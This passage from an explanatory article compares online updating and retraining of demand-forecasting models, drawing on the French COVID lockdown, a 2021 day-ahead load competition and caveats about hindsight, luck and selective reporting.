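| Expert weighting | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The filter with slow drift reduced first-month error by 24%, and entering the break increased this reduction to 43%. Adding the break to the filter that otherwise assumed no drift was almost as effective, cutting error from 4.81% to 2.79%. One temporary increase in the gain achieved most of the improvement. Entering the date by hand is realistic for a government-announced lockdown, but a supplier doesn't know when each household will change its habits.

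Italy locked down a week before France, and Obst and colleagues applied the changes in the Italian model to the French one. Over the first two days, this gave a root mean squared error of 1,984 megawatts, compared with 2,674 for the filter with a break and 3,005 for the fixed GAM. But Italian demand recovered sooner, and in the last period the transferred model had an error of 6.09%, almost twice that of the fixed GAM.

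Expert weighting benefited from a forecaster that treated every day as a Saturday. Although its own error in the first month was 6.09%, including it reduced the combined error from 3.01% to 2.54%, because it underestimated demand while the other models overestimated it. Obst and colleagues added it because weekday demand in lockdown had come to resemble Saturday demand. The replay includes it from March 16, before operators had seen that pattern in France.

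The errors are also lower than they would have been in practice because the models received observed temperatures rather than weather forecasts.

### The post-COVID load competition

A 2021 competition removed more of this hindsight by making entrants submit each forecast before they received the true values. *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules and results. For each of 30 days, entrants forecast the full day's hourly demand in an undisclosed city, using readings up to 8:00 the previous day. They received one new day of data at a time. The data were about two months old, from January and February 2021.

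Twenty of the 239 registered entrants finished the competition, and only nine clearly beat a benchmark that repeated demand from the latest comparable day. All the leading teams retrained or updated their models with recent data.

De Vilmarest and Goude won with a mean absolute error of 10.84 megawatts, about 1% of the city's average demand. The second-place error was 11.85 megawatts (Farrokhabadi, *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*). The winners' later paper, *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (2021), presents a simplified version of their method and compares its parts over the competition period. The table gives the errors in megawatts. Every model, including the fixed ones, also received a correction based on its recent errors.

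| Treatment | Autoregression | Linear regression | GAM | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed since January 2020 | 14.6 | 22.8 | 22.7 | 16.7 |
| Kalman filter, no drift | 20.5 | 15.7 | 17.0 | 22.9 |
| Kalman filter, drift estimated before 2020 | 14.4 | 14.9 | 15.3 | 13.0 |
| Kalman filter, drift set from 2020 data | 14.3 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| Drift estimated continuously | 14.4 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 12.5 |

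This table directly compares online updating with retraining. For linear regression, a Kalman filter that assumes no drift gives the same result as refitting the model every day to all past data, with equal weights and a small penalty on large coefficients. Daily refitting reduced the error by 31%, while the filter with drift set from 2020 data reduced it by 51%. For the neural network, only the last layer changed. Refitting that layer to all past data made the forecasts worse than leaving it unchanged, but tracking drift improved them.

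De Vilmarest and Goude also retrained daily a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its error was 15.0 megawatts, higher than the tracked linear regression's, but the two models differ in more than how they were updated.

The assumed amount of drift made a large difference. Estimating it from the years before the pandemic made the updates to the linear regression too small. De Vilmarest and Goude's method VIKING estimates the drift and the noise continuously. For each of the four models, its published error was at most 0.3 megawatts higher than that of the best Kalman setting. They improved VIKING after the competition, so this result benefited somewhat from hindsight.

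The final forecast combined 28 versions of these models by expert weighting and had an error of 10.9 megawatts. The best single version had an error of 11.2 megawatts, but an operator couldn't have known in advance which version would be best.

During the competition, de Vilmarest and Goude repeatedly changed their system by hand. They started with 18 forecasts chosen from a pool of 72, later found that a programming error had corrupted two of them, and on one day relied on a single model because it had done well the previous week. Keeping the original system would have reduced their error from 10.84 to 10.51 megawatts. The manual changes followed recent noise, much as online updates do when the learning rate is too high.

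The evidence from financial forecasting is weaker. trading-models desk's *What actually matters in Jane Street’s prediction problems* (2026) quotes E. Volkova, an entrant in the trading firm's 2024–25 contest, who reported that daily updates improved the validation score by 0.008, compared with 0.0007 from combining models. These figures come from one entrant's tests on past data and don't measure what the updates gained on later market data.

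### One history and no control group

A replay of recorded data can run the fixed and adaptive models on the same days. This comparison is fair for national electricity demand, because a different forecast would hardly have changed how much electricity people used. It is less reliable for cloud workloads if forecasts determine how many servers run, because a better forecast can then change the load on each server, and the recorded loads would not show that change.

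Comparing errors before and after a disruption is much less reliable. In the competition data, the same fixed autoregression had an error of 27.0 megawatts in January and February 2020, before the pandemic, and 14.6 megawatts in the competition period a year later. The model was not updated in between, so the later period was probably easier to forecast.

The French data contain thousands of half-hourly readings from the lockdown but only one transition into it. Even a fair replay shows only that the filter with a break would have done better than the fixed GAM in that transition. A slow economic decline might favor a different method or produce a smaller gain.

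Competitions prevent entrants from adjusting a forecast after seeing the answer, but their rankings can't isolate the effect of updating because entrants also differ in data preparation, models and skill. Luck also affects rankings in a short test. If 20 equally good methods had monthly errors that varied by 5% through chance alone, the best would typically look about 9% better than average. Farrokhabadi and colleagues found evidence that the winner was better than the others, but they couldn't distinguish among the entrants in second to fifth place.

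In live systems, people often correct the forecasts when a model fails. Obst and colleagues report that errors of about 5% in the first weeks of lockdown forced EDF's experts to do this. The published comparison uses uncorrected forecasts, so it doesn't show whether the adaptive models would have beaten the experts. A record of only the corrected forecasts wouldn't show how badly the model had failed. To measure both, an operator would have to run the old and new models side by side and save their raw forecasts and any corrections before the true values arrive.

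Published results can also leave out failures. A company has little reason to report an adaptive system that it switched off, and researchers usually emphasize their strongest results. The abstract of *AdaptLSTM* reports that, under artificial drift, the method kept 54% of the gain from constant updating for machines and 96% for containers. On the same data without artificial drift, it kept 36% for machines and none for containers.
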